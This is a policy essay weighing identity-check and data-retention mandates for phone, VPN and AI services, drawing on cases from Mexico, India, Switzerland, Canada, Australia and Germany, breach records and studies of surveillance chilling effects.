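Mexico has tried three times to register phone users. It created its first registry, RENAUT, in 2009, mainly to combat extortion and kidnapping by phone. Customers could register by text message, and some protested by registering their phones in the name of President Felipe Calderón. Congress repealed the scheme in 2012. The GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, reports that a Mexican assessment found 40 percent more extortion calls a day and 8 percent more kidnappings in 2010 than in 2009. According to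 the assessment, it was wrong to assume that criminals would use cards registered in their own names, and registration gave them a reason to steal phones or use other people's identities.

These figures make it unlikely that registration greatly reduced extortion. They do not prove that it increased crime, because violence in Mexico was already rising as drug cartels fought each other and the army.

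In 2021 Mexico's Congress created a second registry, PANAUT, which would have included biometric data. The Supreme Court struck it down in April 2022, before it began operating, so it provides no evidence about how registration affects crime. A third scheme, which began in January 2026, requires phone companies to link each mobile number to an identified person or company. The original deadline for existing customers was June 30, 2026. The companies hold the records themselves, and there is no central biometric database.

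By 2021 more than 150 countries required SIM registration. In a 2016 report on these laws, the GSMA found no empirical evidence that they directly reduce crime. The GSMA represents mobile operators, which pay for the checks, so it has a reason to be skeptical, and its finding doesn't show that registration has no effect. Because countries introduced registration in different years, researchers could compare them as Maennig and Wilhelm did for data retention. A convincing study would also have to separate the effects of registration from those of other changes, such as smartphones and encrypted messaging, which gave offenders new ways to communicate during the same years.

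### Who remains in the records

If capable offenders leave a service to evade its checks and almost everyone else stays, the provider still has to store nearly as much personal data, but the offenders who remain in its records are mostly careless ones. Suppose a service has 1,000 dangerous users, and 100 of them would each do ten times as much harm as one of the other 900 because they are more capable. The expected harm is 900 + (100 × 10) = 1,900 units. If all 100 leave, the records still cover 90 percent of the dangerous users but only 47 percent of the expected harm.

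Arrest figures would not show whether the most dangerous people were using something else. A provider could truthfully report hundreds of successful identifications a year even if they were.

Supporters of mandates can reply that many offenders are careless, including well-funded companies with strong reasons to hide. Ryan Schaefer asked ChatGPT about the cars he had damaged and left the conversation on his phone. Anthropic traced some DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers and matched metadata from Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff. But Anthropic identified these companies without checking passports, which supports keeping and analyzing metadata more than it supports collecting identity documents.

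Friction can also deter people who never look for a way around it. Someone who is angry for an evening may give up when a service asks for a passport, even though they could set up a downloaded model in a few hours. The disagreement is about how many capable users would stay because leaving is too much trouble. If half of them did in the example above, the records would cover 74 percent of the expected harm.

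Cases solved through a provider's own records cannot show how often offenders evade identity checks and logging, because they include only offenders careless enough to leave a trail in those records. Researchers would need cases that police solved in other ways, for example through an informant or a seized computer. They could then check how many of those offenders had used a closed model under their own name, a resold or borrowed account, or an open-weight model. A large share using closed models under their own names would support the mandates.

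The other useful test compares misuse before and after a mandate, in places that adopt it and places that do not. If attacks through closed models fell and attacks through open-weight models rose by the same amount, the mandate would only have moved offenders. If the total fell, the added friction would have deterred some of them. Investigators would have to record which model an attacker used, even when it ran on the attacker's own machine. Providers could start smaller by tracking how many users who fail or abandon an identity check return through another account, though they would miss anyone who switched to an open-weight model.

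## Providers that leave or redesign their services

Providers can also avoid a mandate by leaving a country's market, moving their servers out of the country, or changing the service so that it has nothing to record. Much of the evidence comes from virtual private networks (VPNs), which route a customer's traffic through their own servers so that websites receive the server's network address instead of the customer's. Many VPN companies promise to keep no logs, so a retention mandate would prevent them from offering what their customers pay for.

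### India's 2022 directions

On April 28, 2022, India's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, ordered data centers, VPN companies, cloud companies and virtual server providers to register their customers. CERT-In's *Directions under sub-section (6) of section 70B of the Information Technology Act* (2022) requires validated names, addresses and contact numbers, the dates and purpose of the hire, and the customer's "ownership pattern". Companies must also record the email and network address each customer signed up with and every network address they assign to that customer. They must keep these records for at least five years after the customer leaves. A separate direction requires service providers and companies in general to keep the last 180 days of logs from all their computer systems and to store those logs in India.

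CERT-In issued its directions because companies involved in cyberattacks sometimes lacked the records it needed to investigate. The directions created a KYC duty for compute providers almost two years before the US Commerce Department proposed one, and the duty covers domestic as well as foreign customers. Violators can face up to a year in prison, according to The Leaflet.

The main problem for VPN companies was the record of which customer had been assigned which address. If police found a VPN's address in the logs of a hacked server, they could ask the company who had been using it at the time. A company without this record could not answer, which was the main reason many customers used the service.

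ExpressVPN announced on June 2 that it was removing its Indian servers, and Surfshark followed within days. NordVPN and Hide.me also pulled out. CERT-In's *Extension of timelines for enforcement of Cyber Security Directions* (2022) gave small companies more time, and also gave VPN and cloud companies more time to set up customer validation. Proton VPN left shortly before the new deadline of September 25, according to TechRadar's *"This is against everything we stand for," Proton VPN exits India*.

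These companies removed their servers from India but kept their Indian customers. ExpressVPN offered "virtual locations", which are servers in Singapore and the UK with IP addresses registered in India, so customers abroad could still appear to be in India. The Record's *ExpressVPN pulls servers out of India over cybersecurity law* reports that the company promised to bring its physical servers back if India allowed VPNs to operate without logs.

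According to The Wire's *ExpressVPN Removes Indian-Based Servers, Says Centre’s New Rules ‘Limit Internet Freedom’*, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, the responsible minister, had said that VPN companies unwilling to follow the rules were "free to leave India". The government got no customer records from the companies that left, and it lost some leverage over them, since police can more easily order a company to monitor a suspect on a server in Mumbai than on one in Singapore. CERT-In maintained that its rules also bound foreign VPNs with Indian customers, but CPO Magazine noted that it was unclear how hard the government would press them to comply. The government did have other means of pressure, and in January 2025 TechCrunch reported that Apple and Google had removed several VPN apps, including Hide.me's, from their Indian app stores on government orders.

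The directions probably worked better on cloud companies and data centers, because a data center can't move to Singapore and many Indian businesses want servers nearby. The VPN departures are therefore weak evidence of how the large compute providers would respond to an AI mandate.

### Switzerland's surveillance ordinance

Switzerland already makes phone and internet companies such as Swisscom keep six months of metadata. In January 2025 its government, the Federal Council, proposed extending surveillance duties to many more online services by revising an ordinance, a regulation that does not need a vote in parliament.

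The draft would have required services with at least 5,000 users to identify those users, and services with a million users to meet the full set of duties. Larger services would have had to store metadata for six months and, in some cases, give the authorities real-time access, according to *Digital companies balk at Swiss plans to tighten surveillance rules* (Tar, 2025). Companies would also have had to remove any encryption they had applied themselves.

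The authorities wanted to update the rules for new technology and clarify companies' duties. The changes are also arguably fairer, because Swisscom has to keep a record of a phone call while a messaging app that carries the same conversation may not have to. The Swiss Post and Telecommunications Surveillance Service's *Frequently Asked Questions* defends retention on the grounds that the companies hold the data, not the state. Prosecutors can get it only if they strongly suspect a serious crime and other methods have failed. The EU's Court of Justice rejected a similar argument in *SpaceNet*, but its rulings do not bind Switzerland. The canton of Basel-Landschaft welcomed the changes.

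Parties from the Greens to the right-wing Swiss People's Party opposed Switzerland's draft digital surveillance plan, according to Le News' *Swiss digital surveillance plan heavily criticised* (2025). Swico (2025), the digital industry's trade association, objected that nobody had shown that investigators' existing powers were insufficient. Critics also proposed using a "quick freeze", a form of preservation order, instead.

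In July 2025, Proton, a Geneva company known for encrypted email, chose to host the servers for its AI service outside Switzerland because of the proposed changes, according to Swissinfo's *Proton does not trust Switzerland to host its AI servers* (2025). The government had not yet decided on the changes. Proton began moving infrastructure to Germany but kept its headquarters in Geneva. Its chief executive, Andy Yen, later said the company was still prepared to leave Switzerland "if necessary".

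Both chambers of parliament then considered identical motions telling the Federal Council to fundamentally rework the draft and consult again. Parliament accepted the proposal, according to TechRadar's *Switzerland will revise proposed law change after backlash from tech industry*. By February 2026, the justice department had ordered an outside impact assessment and the government was preparing a second consultation (Bodoky, 2026). In September, Zhang's *Switzerland juggles fighting crime against threat to tech-privacy industry* (2026) still described a conflict between policing cybercrime and protecting firms like Proton.

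*Bundesrat gefährdet Swissness* (2026), an opinion piece in Bilanz, cites a study by the consultancy Swiss Economics that predicts losses of up to 36 billion francs and about 220,000 jobs by 2035. Fongit, a Geneva start-up foundation that was an early investor in Proton, commissioned the study. The two figures are hard to reconcile, because the financial losses equal less than half a percent of Swiss output a year, while the job losses equal about 4 percent of all Swiss jobs.

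### Lavabit and the Canadian threats

Lavabit, an encrypted email service in Texas with about 400,000 users, shut down. In the summer of 2013 the FBI wanted to monitor one customer, widely understood to be Edward Snowden, who had leaked secret documents about American surveillance. A court ordered the owner, Ladar Levison, to hand over the encryption keys that protected every customer's traffic. Levison first supplied them on paper in tiny type, and the court fined him $5,000 a day until he produced a usable copy. He then closed the service on August 8. No law had required Lavabit to retain anything, but because of its design, giving the FBI the keys to monitor one customer exposed all of them.

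Companies are threatening to leave Canada over Bill C-22, a "lawful access" bill that would give police and intelligence agencies more power to obtain communications data. According to *I Obviously Believe It Can* (Geist, 2026), the Senate passed the bill by 58 votes to 6 on December 3, 2026, and returned it to the House of Commons with amendments. Michael Geist, a Canadian law professor, urged senators to change the bill.

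The bill would let the government require providers to keep metadata on all their users for six months and to build in access for the authorities. It defines providers to include any service that creates, stores, processes or transmits information for people in Canada (Geist, 2026, *Tech Exodus*), which appears to cover chatbots.

Supporters consider retention central to the bill. *Doubling Down on Metadata* (Geist, 2026) reports that officials told senators that limiting retention to metadata that providers already collect would "undermine one of the key goals", and that the committee defeated an amendment to impose that limit. The officials' reasoning makes sense, because the limit would spare the companies that had designed their services to collect no metadata. paNOW reports that the authorities would still need legal authorization, such as a warrant, to obtain the data.

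*No Compromise* (Geist, 2026) reports that Windscribe, a Toronto VPN company, told senators it "would have no choice but to leave Canada" if the bill passed unchanged. Psiphon, which helps people get around censorship, also plans to leave, and DuckDuckGo says it would withdraw its VPN. Signal, the encrypted messaging app, says it would leave rather than weaken its service, but *Signal VP reminds lawmakers the secure messaging app won’t comply* (Riehl, 2026) notes that Signal has never deliberately cut off a country. In Russia and China, it refused to comply and left it to the governments to block the app. Canada might therefore have to choose between blocking Signal and tolerating its refusal.

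| Provider | Country | Action | Effect on local users |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExpressVPN, NordVPN, Surfshark | India, 2022 | Removed servers | Service continued from abroad |
| Proton | Switzerland, 2025 | Put AI servers abroad | Service continued |
| Apple | UK, 2025 | Withdrew optional encryption for cloud data after an access order | Service continued without that feature |
| Lavabit | US, 2013 | Closed | Service ended |
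| Signal, Windscribe, Psiphon, DuckDuckGo | Canada, 2026 | Threatened to leave or withdraw a product | None so far |

Geist argues that the companies are not bluffing when they threaten to leave. India's experience with VPNs supports that view, but it also suggests that "leaving" may mean moving servers out of the country while still selling to customers there. A company also risks very little by threatening to leave while legislators can still change the bill.

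### When leaving pays

Suppose a company earns $100 million a year, of which 2 percent, or $2 million, comes from a country that adopts a mandate. If the company leaves, it loses the $2 million. If it complies, customers elsewhere may stop trusting its privacy promises. Should 3 percent of them cancel, it would lose 3 percent of $98 million, or $2.94 million, so leaving would save it $940,000 a year. More generally, a company does better to leave if:

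revenue lost elsewhere + cost of complying > revenue from the country

If complying costs nothing, the company breaks even if it loses about 2.04 percent of its customers elsewhere. If complying costs $500,000 a year, the break-even point falls to about 1.5 percent. The example assumes customers everywhere are equally profitable.

Privacy-focused companies leave first because their customers chose them for a promise of privacy that a mandate would break. Most users of a general-purpose chatbot chose it for other reasons. If only 0.1 percent of them cancelled, the same company would lose $98,000 elsewhere, and it would stay unless compliance cost more than about $1.9 million. Large companies also have offices, staff and business customers in the country, which make leaving more expensive and give regulators something to penalize.

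VPN companies in India moved their servers abroad and kept serving Indian customers, which was cheaper than leaving the market or complying. If the company in the example lost only a tenth of its local customers by doing this, it would lose $200,000 in revenue. This option works as long as the government does not block the service.

A company based in the country has a harder choice. Windscribe has its headquarters in Toronto, so it can't escape Canadian law by turning away Canadian customers. It would have to move out of Canada, but if it stayed, it could lose customers all over the world.

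### What fixed costs do to small competitors

Suppose a retention mandate forces every provider to spend $1 million a year on a secure archive, legal advice and on-call staff. A provider with 10 million paying customers would spend 10 cents on each, while one with 50,000 would spend $20. If both charge $120 a year, compliance would take a sixth of the small provider's revenue and less than 0.1% of the large one's. The small provider may have to raise its prices, sell itself to a larger rival or leave the market.

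A mandate could therefore strengthen the biggest AI companies even if they lobbied against it. The state would still get most of the records it wanted because most people use the biggest services, but users would have fewer private alternatives.

Exempting small companies helps. Switzerland's draft increased duties at 5,000 and one million users, though 5,000 is a low threshold for a free app that may earn almost nothing. A service approaching one million users might also delay growing or split in two to avoid the full duties.

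Geist adds that American competitors face no general retention law at home. This gives them an advantage in serving customers outside Canada. The advantage is smaller within Canada because the bill also covers foreign companies that serve people there, though Canada may struggle to enforce it against them.

### AI services the operator cannot read

A provider can also stay and redesign its service. Encrypted messaging is a partial precedent, since the keys are held on the two users' phones and the company carries text it can't read. This is harder with a chatbot because the model has to process the words and usually runs on the provider's machines.

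Proton's chatbot, Lumo, encrypts saved chats with keys that only the user controls, so someone who seized the stored history could not read it. The server still has to decrypt each prompt to answer it, and users must trust Proton not to keep a copy.

Confidential computing goes further and tries to keep the operator out while the model is running. The processor sets aside a protected area of memory that even the machine's administrator cannot read. A request then takes four steps:

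1. The server loads its software into the protected area. The processor calculates a fingerprint of that software and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip.
2. The user's device checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with a public list of approved software. This check is called remote attestation.
3. If they match, the device encrypts the prompt so that only that protected area can open it.
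4. The model answers inside the protected area, and the software encrypts the answer for the user and discards its own copies.

Apple introduced a service of this kind, Private Cloud Compute, in 2024. Apple publishes the server software so that outside researchers can check that it contains no logging.

Saying that the operator "cannot read" users' data is still an exaggeration, because users have to trust the chip manufacturer and the operator has physical access to the machines. In October 2025, academic researchers demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack that used less than $1,000 of equipment to extract keys from the protected areas of widely used server processors. The operator also usually keeps metadata, such as which account sent a request and when.

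The design also makes misuse harder to detect. A safety classifier can run inside the protected area and refuse a dangerous request, but staff can't read the conversation to check whether the classifier was right. OpenAI's reviewers could not have examined the Tumbler Ridge shooter's chats on such a system. Anthropic's search for nearly identical prompts across thousands of accounts would also have been much harder.

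### Whether a mandate would outlaw them

These services could comply with a metadata mandate by logging accounts, times and network addresses while the content stayed protected. The mandate would be a problem for services that work without accounts or deliberately discard network addresses. The EU's 2006 Directive would have burdened those services less than the Canadian bill would, because it covered only data that companies already generated or processed.

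The effect of a content mandate would depend heavily on its wording. If the law only required the provider to store conversations, the provider could keep encrypted copies and leave the keys with users. That might satisfy the law, but investigators would still need the user's key or device to read the conversations. If the law required readable copies, the provider would have to change the software to send each conversation out of the protected area, which would end the protection for everyone the mandate covered.

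The Swiss draft's duty to remove encryption had an exception for end-to-end encryption of messages between customers. This exception might not cover chatbot conversations, because one "end" is the provider's own machine. A legislature that wants to leave private AI services legal would have to write an exception that covers them explicitly.

Secret orders would be especially hard to carry out. Geist notes that the Canadian bill forbids providers to reveal the requests they receive. But adding logging to a provider's software would change its fingerprint, and users' devices would not connect until the provider put the new version on the public list, where researchers could inspect it. The provider would have to abandon public verification, withdraw the service from Canada or risk exposing the order.

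## Breaches, secondary uses and self-censorship

Most providers will obey a mandate rather than leave the country or rebuild their services to escape it. They will accumulate copies of passports and logs of conversations, which thieves can steal and officials can put to new uses. Users who know about these records may say less.

### Stolen identity documents

The chat platform Discord contracted some of its customer support to 5CA, whose staff reviewed photos of government IDs from users appealing decisions about their age. In 2025 an intruder broke into 5CA's systems and tried to extort a ransom from Discord. The intruder may have seen the ID photos of about 70,000 users, according to Discord's *Update on a Security Incident Involving Third-Party Customer Service* (2025), along with names, email and network addresses, partial card numbers and messages to support staff.

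SecurityWeek's *Discord Says 70,000 Users Had IDs Exposed in Recent Data Breach* reports that the hackers claimed to have more than 2 million ID photos. The hackers had a reason to exaggerate because they wanted money, and Discord had a reason to give a low figure.

The contractor held these photos because of appeals. A provider can delete an ID image as soon as its software accepts the user, but it has to keep the images of people who contest a rejection so that staff can review them. A check that wrongly rejects many people therefore creates a larger store of documents that could be stolen.

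In February 2026 another of Discord's vendors, Persona, came under scrutiny over its handling of user information, as Fortune (2026) reported. Persona also checks IDs for Anthropic and OpenAI. When one company serves several AI providers, a single successful attack on it could expose the customers of all of them.

### Salt Typhoon

The 1994 Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA) requires American phone companies to be able to set up wiretaps and supply call records when the authorities have a court order or other lawful authorization (EPIC, 2025). In 2024, US officials found that the Chinese hacking group Salt Typhoon had penetrated several phone companies.

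The hackers stole large amounts of data on who people communicated with, when and where, and in some cases intercepted audio and text, according to The Record. Their targets included officials from both presidential campaigns. They also copied some information that law enforcement had requested under court orders, according to a joint FBI and CISA statement quoted by TechTarget. A foreign government could use such information to learn which of its agents the FBI was watching.

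This case only partly supports the opponents of lawful-access rules who often cite it. A senior FBI official told reporters that the systems for wiretap requests were just one of several targets (Nextgov, *Chinese telecom espionage began with ‘much broader’ aims, officials say*, 2024). Officials believed the hackers wanted wide access to Americans' information (Fortune, 2024). Phone companies also keep call records for billing, so much of the stolen metadata would have existed without any mandate.

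The case is better evidence of how hard it is to remove a capable intruder. Investigators had been working on it since late spring, yet in December officials said the hackers probably still had access. The following August, CISA (2025) and its partners were still warning of overlapping Chinese activity against networks worldwide. An AI company's archive of conversations would be an attractive target for the same kind of group.

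The Federal Communications Commission ruled in January 2025 that CALEA also requires carriers to protect their networks against such attacks, but it withdrew the ruling that November. Carriers were left with an explicit duty to provide access and no equally explicit duty to secure the network as a whole.

### Exposed AI conversations

Most known leaks of AI conversations have resulted from carelessness. In March 2023, a software bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's chats. In January 2025, the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database open to anyone on the internet. It held more than a million lines of logs, including chat histories. Of these examples, the DeepSeek database is the most similar to the archive that a mandate to retain content would create.

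*Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu et al., 2025) describes two more cases. The chatbot company WotNot left over 340,000 private records, which the paper calls chat logs, in unprotected cloud storage. In August 2025, researchers discovered that Google was listing ChatGPT conversations in its search results, some with passport numbers, medical records and employment histories. Users had shared these conversations without realizing that strangers could find them. The ChatGPT leak shows what people put into their chats, though a retention mandate would not have caused it.

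### How retention time and extra copies raise losses

The damage from a breach depends partly on how many records the company holds when the thief arrives. With a steady flow of customers, the expected loss is roughly:

records held = new records per day × days kept

expected annual loss = number of holders × yearly chance of a breach at each × records held × harm per record

A contractor that checks 10,000 IDs a day and deletes each one after a week holds 70,000 at any time, about the number in Discord's estimate. If a law made the contractor keep them for five years, it would hold 18.25 million. Assuming a 1 percent yearly chance of a breach and $50 of harm per ID, the expected loss would rise from $35,000 to about $9.1 million a year. If the AI provider kept its own copies under the same conditions, the combined expected loss would be about $18 million a year.

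The last figure is a little too high, because a second leak of the same passport does less harm than the first. The chance of a breach also depends on the size of the data store. A larger store attracts more skilled thieves, although its owner may spend more on protecting it.

### From serious crime to ordinary offences

Governments can also use retained data for purposes beyond those that justified keeping it. Australia's 2015 retention law requires phone and internet companies to keep two years of metadata. The government had argued for it mainly as a tool against terrorism and other serious crime, but the law let agencies obtain the records without a warrant to enforce any criminal law, as well as laws that carry only fines.

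About 20 agencies authorize roughly 300,000 disclosures in a typical year, according to official annual reports. Drug offences are the largest category and terrorism is a small one. Other categories include theft, property damage and public order offences.

Parliament had reduced the number of agencies with direct access from about 80 to about 20, but an older telecommunications law let other bodies demand the same records under their own legal powers. The industry's trade association told a parliamentary inquiry that dozens did so, including local councils. In 2020 the committee in charge recommended closing this route and allowing access to stored records only for more serious offences.

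The law requires agencies to get a warrant before searching the records for a journalist's source. In April 2017 the Australian Federal Police admitted that an officer investigating a leak from within the police had obtained a journalist's call records without one. The commissioner, Andrew Colvin, blamed human error. The police destroyed the records, but the investigators had already read them.

New uses of retained records can be legitimate. The same records can help find a missing person, and a legislature is entitled to decide that drug trafficking justifies access. But the main intrusion, recording everyone, has already happened by the time someone proposes the next use, so each addition looks minor. In the EU, the permitted purpose for keeping everyone's network addresses widened from serious crime to illegal file sharing in less than four years.

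AI records would be useful to even more people. The 20 million ChatGPT conversations produced in the New York Times case went to civil litigants, not the police. Companies can also use the records themselves. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026, and past chats help determine which ones a user sees if the memory feature is on. A mandate that did not prohibit commercial use of the retained copies could give companies more data for targeting advertisements.

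### Reading and searching after the Snowden disclosures

In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents from Edward Snowden about surveillance by the US National Security Agency (NSA). The disclosures gave researchers a date when many people suddenly learned that the government might be watching what they did online.

Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, studied monthly views of 48 English Wikipedia articles from January 2012 to August 2014. The articles matched terms such as "dirty bomb" on a terrorism watch list that the Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media. Penney fitted this equation:

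views = a + b × month + c × (1 after the disclosures, 0 before) + d × (months since the disclosures)

Here *c* is the immediate rise or fall, and *d* is the change in the monthly trend. Penney repeated the analysis without the Hamas article, whose page views had risen sharply during two wars in Gaza, and then compared the most sensitive articles with articles about security agencies.

| Articles | Immediate change in monthly views | Trend afterwards |
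|---|---|---|
| All 48 on terrorism | −853,586 (29 percent) | No significant change |
| The same without Hamas | −540,318 (18 percent) | Turned from growth to decline |
| The 31 most sensitive | −262,075 (27 percent) | Turned from growth to decline |
| 25 on security agencies | −1,099 (not significant) | Slight growth (not significant) |

The comparison makes it unlikely that a general fall in Wikipedia traffic explains the result. But Penney had no true control group, because the disclosures could affect everyone. Removing a single article also changed the finding about the trend, and the data count page views rather than readers. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 may have raised interest in terrorism just before the disclosures, so some of the fall may have been a return to normal.

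*Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (Marthews and Tucker, 2015) used Google data on 282 search terms in 11 countries. Almost 6,000 people rated how likely each term was to get someone into trouble with the US government or embarrass them in front of friends or family. Searches for terms with an above-average risk of government trouble fell by roughly 10 percent compared with other terms, and the fall was larger in the United States than elsewhere. In other countries, searches that could cause trouble with a friend also declined.

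Nothing similar happened at the same time of year in 2012, so the season does not explain the result. The size of the effect is less certain. Google publishes a relative index, not search counts, so nobody can tell how many searches people avoided. Even the terms on the government watch list, which included "agriculture", scored an average of only 1.62 out of 5 for risk of government trouble. StatsChat's *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014) called the change in American searches small but definite, and described a claim that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words as a wild exaggeration.

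Preibusch's *Privacy Behaviors After Snowden* found that American web users' interest in privacy rose briefly and then returned to its earlier level or below. The anonymity network Tor gained at most 15,000 American users in the following weeks. These findings do not contradict the other two studies, since installing Tor takes more effort than avoiding an article about bombs. But they count against the idea that the disclosures changed most people's habits. In a Pew Research Center survey, 17 percent of Americans who knew about the surveillance programs said they had changed how they used search engines.

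All of this research concerns one event in June 2013, when existing surveillance became widely known. A retention law that few have heard of might have almost no effect on what people search for, at least until someone appears in court because of a stored conversation.

### What people tell chatbots

No study described here measured whether a retention law or an identity check changes what people ask a chatbot about health, law or mental distress. The available evidence is indirect and comes from research on attitudes, studies of small groups of users, and experiments with promises made by the chatbot itself.

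Surveys suggest that many people worry about privacy but confide in chatbots anyway. Of the 300 American ChatGPT users whom Tran and colleagues surveyed, 82 percent considered chatbot conversations sensitive, yet 47 percent had discussed health with ChatGPT and 12.7 percent had sought legal guidance. *Hoovered up as a data point* (Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 211 British users and found that only 7 percent had opted out of letting companies train models on their chats. In *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* (2025), 21 people who used chatbots for mental health support tended to think the benefits outweighed the risks. One of them lived in a rural area with few therapists and might have nobody else to ask if fear of logging kept them from using a chatbot.

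These surveys leave out anyone who has already stopped using chatbots because of privacy fears. Many of the remaining users don't know who can obtain their chats. DuckDuckGo's *Survey* of 1,944 American adults in June 2026 found that only 25 percent knew law enforcement could subpoena chatbot conversations. DuckDuckGo sells privacy products, and PPC Land notes that it ran the survey itself. A survey about legal advice, carried by the broadcaster KVIA, found that half of AI users did not know their ChatGPT conversations could be subpoenaed, and that 65 percent would be concerned if their chats were used in court. Concern expressed in a survey is a poor predictor of behavior, but users may learn about the risk from cases like Bradley Heppner's.

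*The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions* (Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel, 2025) reports an experiment in which participants talked to a chatbot on two days, once about loneliness and once about hobbies. For some, the chatbot was a "friendly stranger" that would forget everything, and for others it was a companion that would remember. People who started with loneliness felt more comfortable with the stranger. Those who started with hobbies enjoyed the companion more, but their comfort did not differ significantly between the two.

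The result suggests that a promise to forget helps with sensitive subjects before users trust a chatbot. It does not show how users would react if an operator stored their conversations for the police. Cox and colleagues also logged conversations with the chatbot that promised to forget, for technical purposes and word counts, so an operator can keep a copy despite such a promise.

Privacy reminders can make people more careful. Seven participants in *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026) said that taking part and using a privacy panel had made them think more about what they submitted. In *I, Robot?* (2025), a researcher who logged their own speech for an AI communication aid noticed growing self-censorship within two weeks. This evidence comes from one person's diary, and the recording covered everyday conversation.

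OpenAI could run a much better test with data from 2025. The court's preservation order covered consumer accounts but exempted ChatGPT Edu. If questions about health, law and distress became less common among consumers after May 2025 but not among Edu users, the publicity around the order would be a likely cause. Students differ from other users, so the study would have to compare changes within each group.

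### What a mandate adds to existing records

Supporters of mandates can reply, largely correctly, that providers already hold most of this data. Christakis (2026), in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, points out that people confide in systems that offer nothing like professional secrecy and whose terms reserve broad rights for the company.

A retention law would add risk mainly for material that providers now discard. If they kept it for a year instead of 30 days, they would hold about 12 times as much of it at any given time. Security rules could offset the added risk, but they would have to cut the yearly chance of a breach by about 92 percent to leave the expected loss unchanged. A provider that discovered a weakness could no longer protect its users by deleting old records before someone exploited the weakness.

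A mandate would also take away some users' privacy choices. In *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), some participants had picked Claude over ChatGPT because of Anthropic's stated privacy protections at the time, and one used Claude almost exclusively for mental health. Others used temporary chats or a service that required no account. These precautions gave them limited control, but a general retention duty would end temporary chats, and an identity duty would end use without an account.

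Identity checks would make leaks of conversations worse even if providers stored no more text than they do now. A thief who steals chats about depression or debt may not know whom to blackmail if the account has only a throwaway email address, but would know if it also had a verified name.

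## Narrower designs

A government can reduce the risks of a mandate by requiring providers to check fewer customers or keep fewer records, since nobody can steal or misuse a record that doesn't exist. Where the government still wants records, cryptography can limit who can read them.

### Checks above a threshold

Egan and Heim's scheme requires identity checks only above a set amount of computing, which exempts almost every customer. The EU's AI Act has a similar threshold for developers. A model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to pose a systemic risk, and its developer has extra duties. Ansari notes that neither this threshold nor the revoked American one covers the computing used to run a finished model.

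A threshold gives investigators a verified name for each of the few customers able to train a frontier model, and nothing on anyone else. Developers can also stay below it by fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing or expanding parts of other models, or letting a model work longer on each question. In Ansari's example, a capability that would normally take 10^26 operations of training might take only 10^24 if the model compensates with repeated attempts and longer reasoning. At $2 per chip-hour and 40 percent utilization, the training bill would fall from about $139 million to $1.4 million, which far more customers could afford.

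A capability threshold depends on what the customer wants to do, regardless of how much computing it takes. Anthropic's and OpenAI's vetting programs already work this way for cybersecurity and biology. Deciding which models are capable enough to require customer checks is difficult because, as Goemans and colleagues point out, tools can add abilities after a developer has tested the model. Google's Big Sleep, for example, found a previously unknown software flaw by combining a language model with a code browser and a debugger. A developer would therefore have to keep retesting models it had already released.

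### Reporting chip-hours without content

A compute provider can report how much computing each customer used without opening any files. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) proposes audits of the computing capacity that cloud companies supply to customers, and rates them as moderately effective and relatively invasive. Export inspectors do not use these audits yet, and the United States has no system for accrediting the outside auditors who might conduct them.

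Such reports would help find an undeclared training run, or a small trading company that rents 10,000 chips, but they would not show what the chips computed. Goemans and colleagues suggest looking for sudden increases in use, which might reveal someone using AI to search large codebases for vulnerabilities. But a legitimate security firm would produce the same increase, and they doubt that misuse will stay unusual enough to stand out.

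The reports would also depend on the provider's honesty. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 indictment in which American prosecutors accuse three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro of smuggling chips to China and showing inspectors dummy servers with serial-number stickers. A false usage report is easier to produce than a dummy server, so an auditor would have to check the reports against something harder to fake, such as the building's electricity use.

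### Quick freeze and the German bill

A preservation order, which Germans call a "quick freeze", applies only once the police have a case, so most people's records are left alone. Germany has debated for years whether such orders could replace general retention. A 2024 plan, described in *Durchbruch im Streit um Vorratsdatenspeicherung* ("Breakthrough in the data retention dispute"), would have let a judge freeze a person's existing and future traffic data on suspicion of a serious crime such as murder or child abuse. In December 2024 the parliamentary group of the liberal FDP introduced a bill for preservation orders alone, the *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Einführung einer Sicherungsanordnung für Verkehrsdaten in der Strafprozessordnung* (FDP-Fraktion, 2024). Parliament did not adopt it.

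The current government wants both. Its bill of June 19, 2026, the *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Einführung einer IP-Adressspeicherung* (Bundesregierung, 2026), would make internet providers keep every customer's IP addresses for three months and would also create a preservation order for other traffic data. The order would work as follows:

1. Prosecutors need factual indications of a crime serious enough to justify collecting traffic data. They can freeze the data of anyone with a personal or geographical link to it, including people who are not suspects.
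2. They can order the freeze themselves for up to three months. Only a court can extend it, by up to three more.
3. The provider stores the frozen data separately and tells no one about the order. It receives €25 for each phone number or other identifier.
4. To see the data, investigators must meet the ordinary conditions for collecting it, which normally include a court's approval.
5. The provider deletes its frozen copy after handing it over, or when the order expires.

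The first two steps are looser than in the 2024 plan, which required a judge at the start. That makes the freeze faster, which matters when providers delete data within days. A domestic power would also help in cross-border cases, because German prosecutors can issue an EU preservation order only if they could issue one in a similar domestic case.

Preservation alone cannot recover deleted data, which is the main objection to relying on it. According to the Bundesregierung, Germany's federal government, internet providers keep the link between an IP address and a customer for a few days at most. The BDK, a detectives' union, argues that this leaves the state "blind" when an address is the only lead. The Bundesrat, which represents the states, welcomed the bill as an important contribution to internal security (Bundesrat, 2026).

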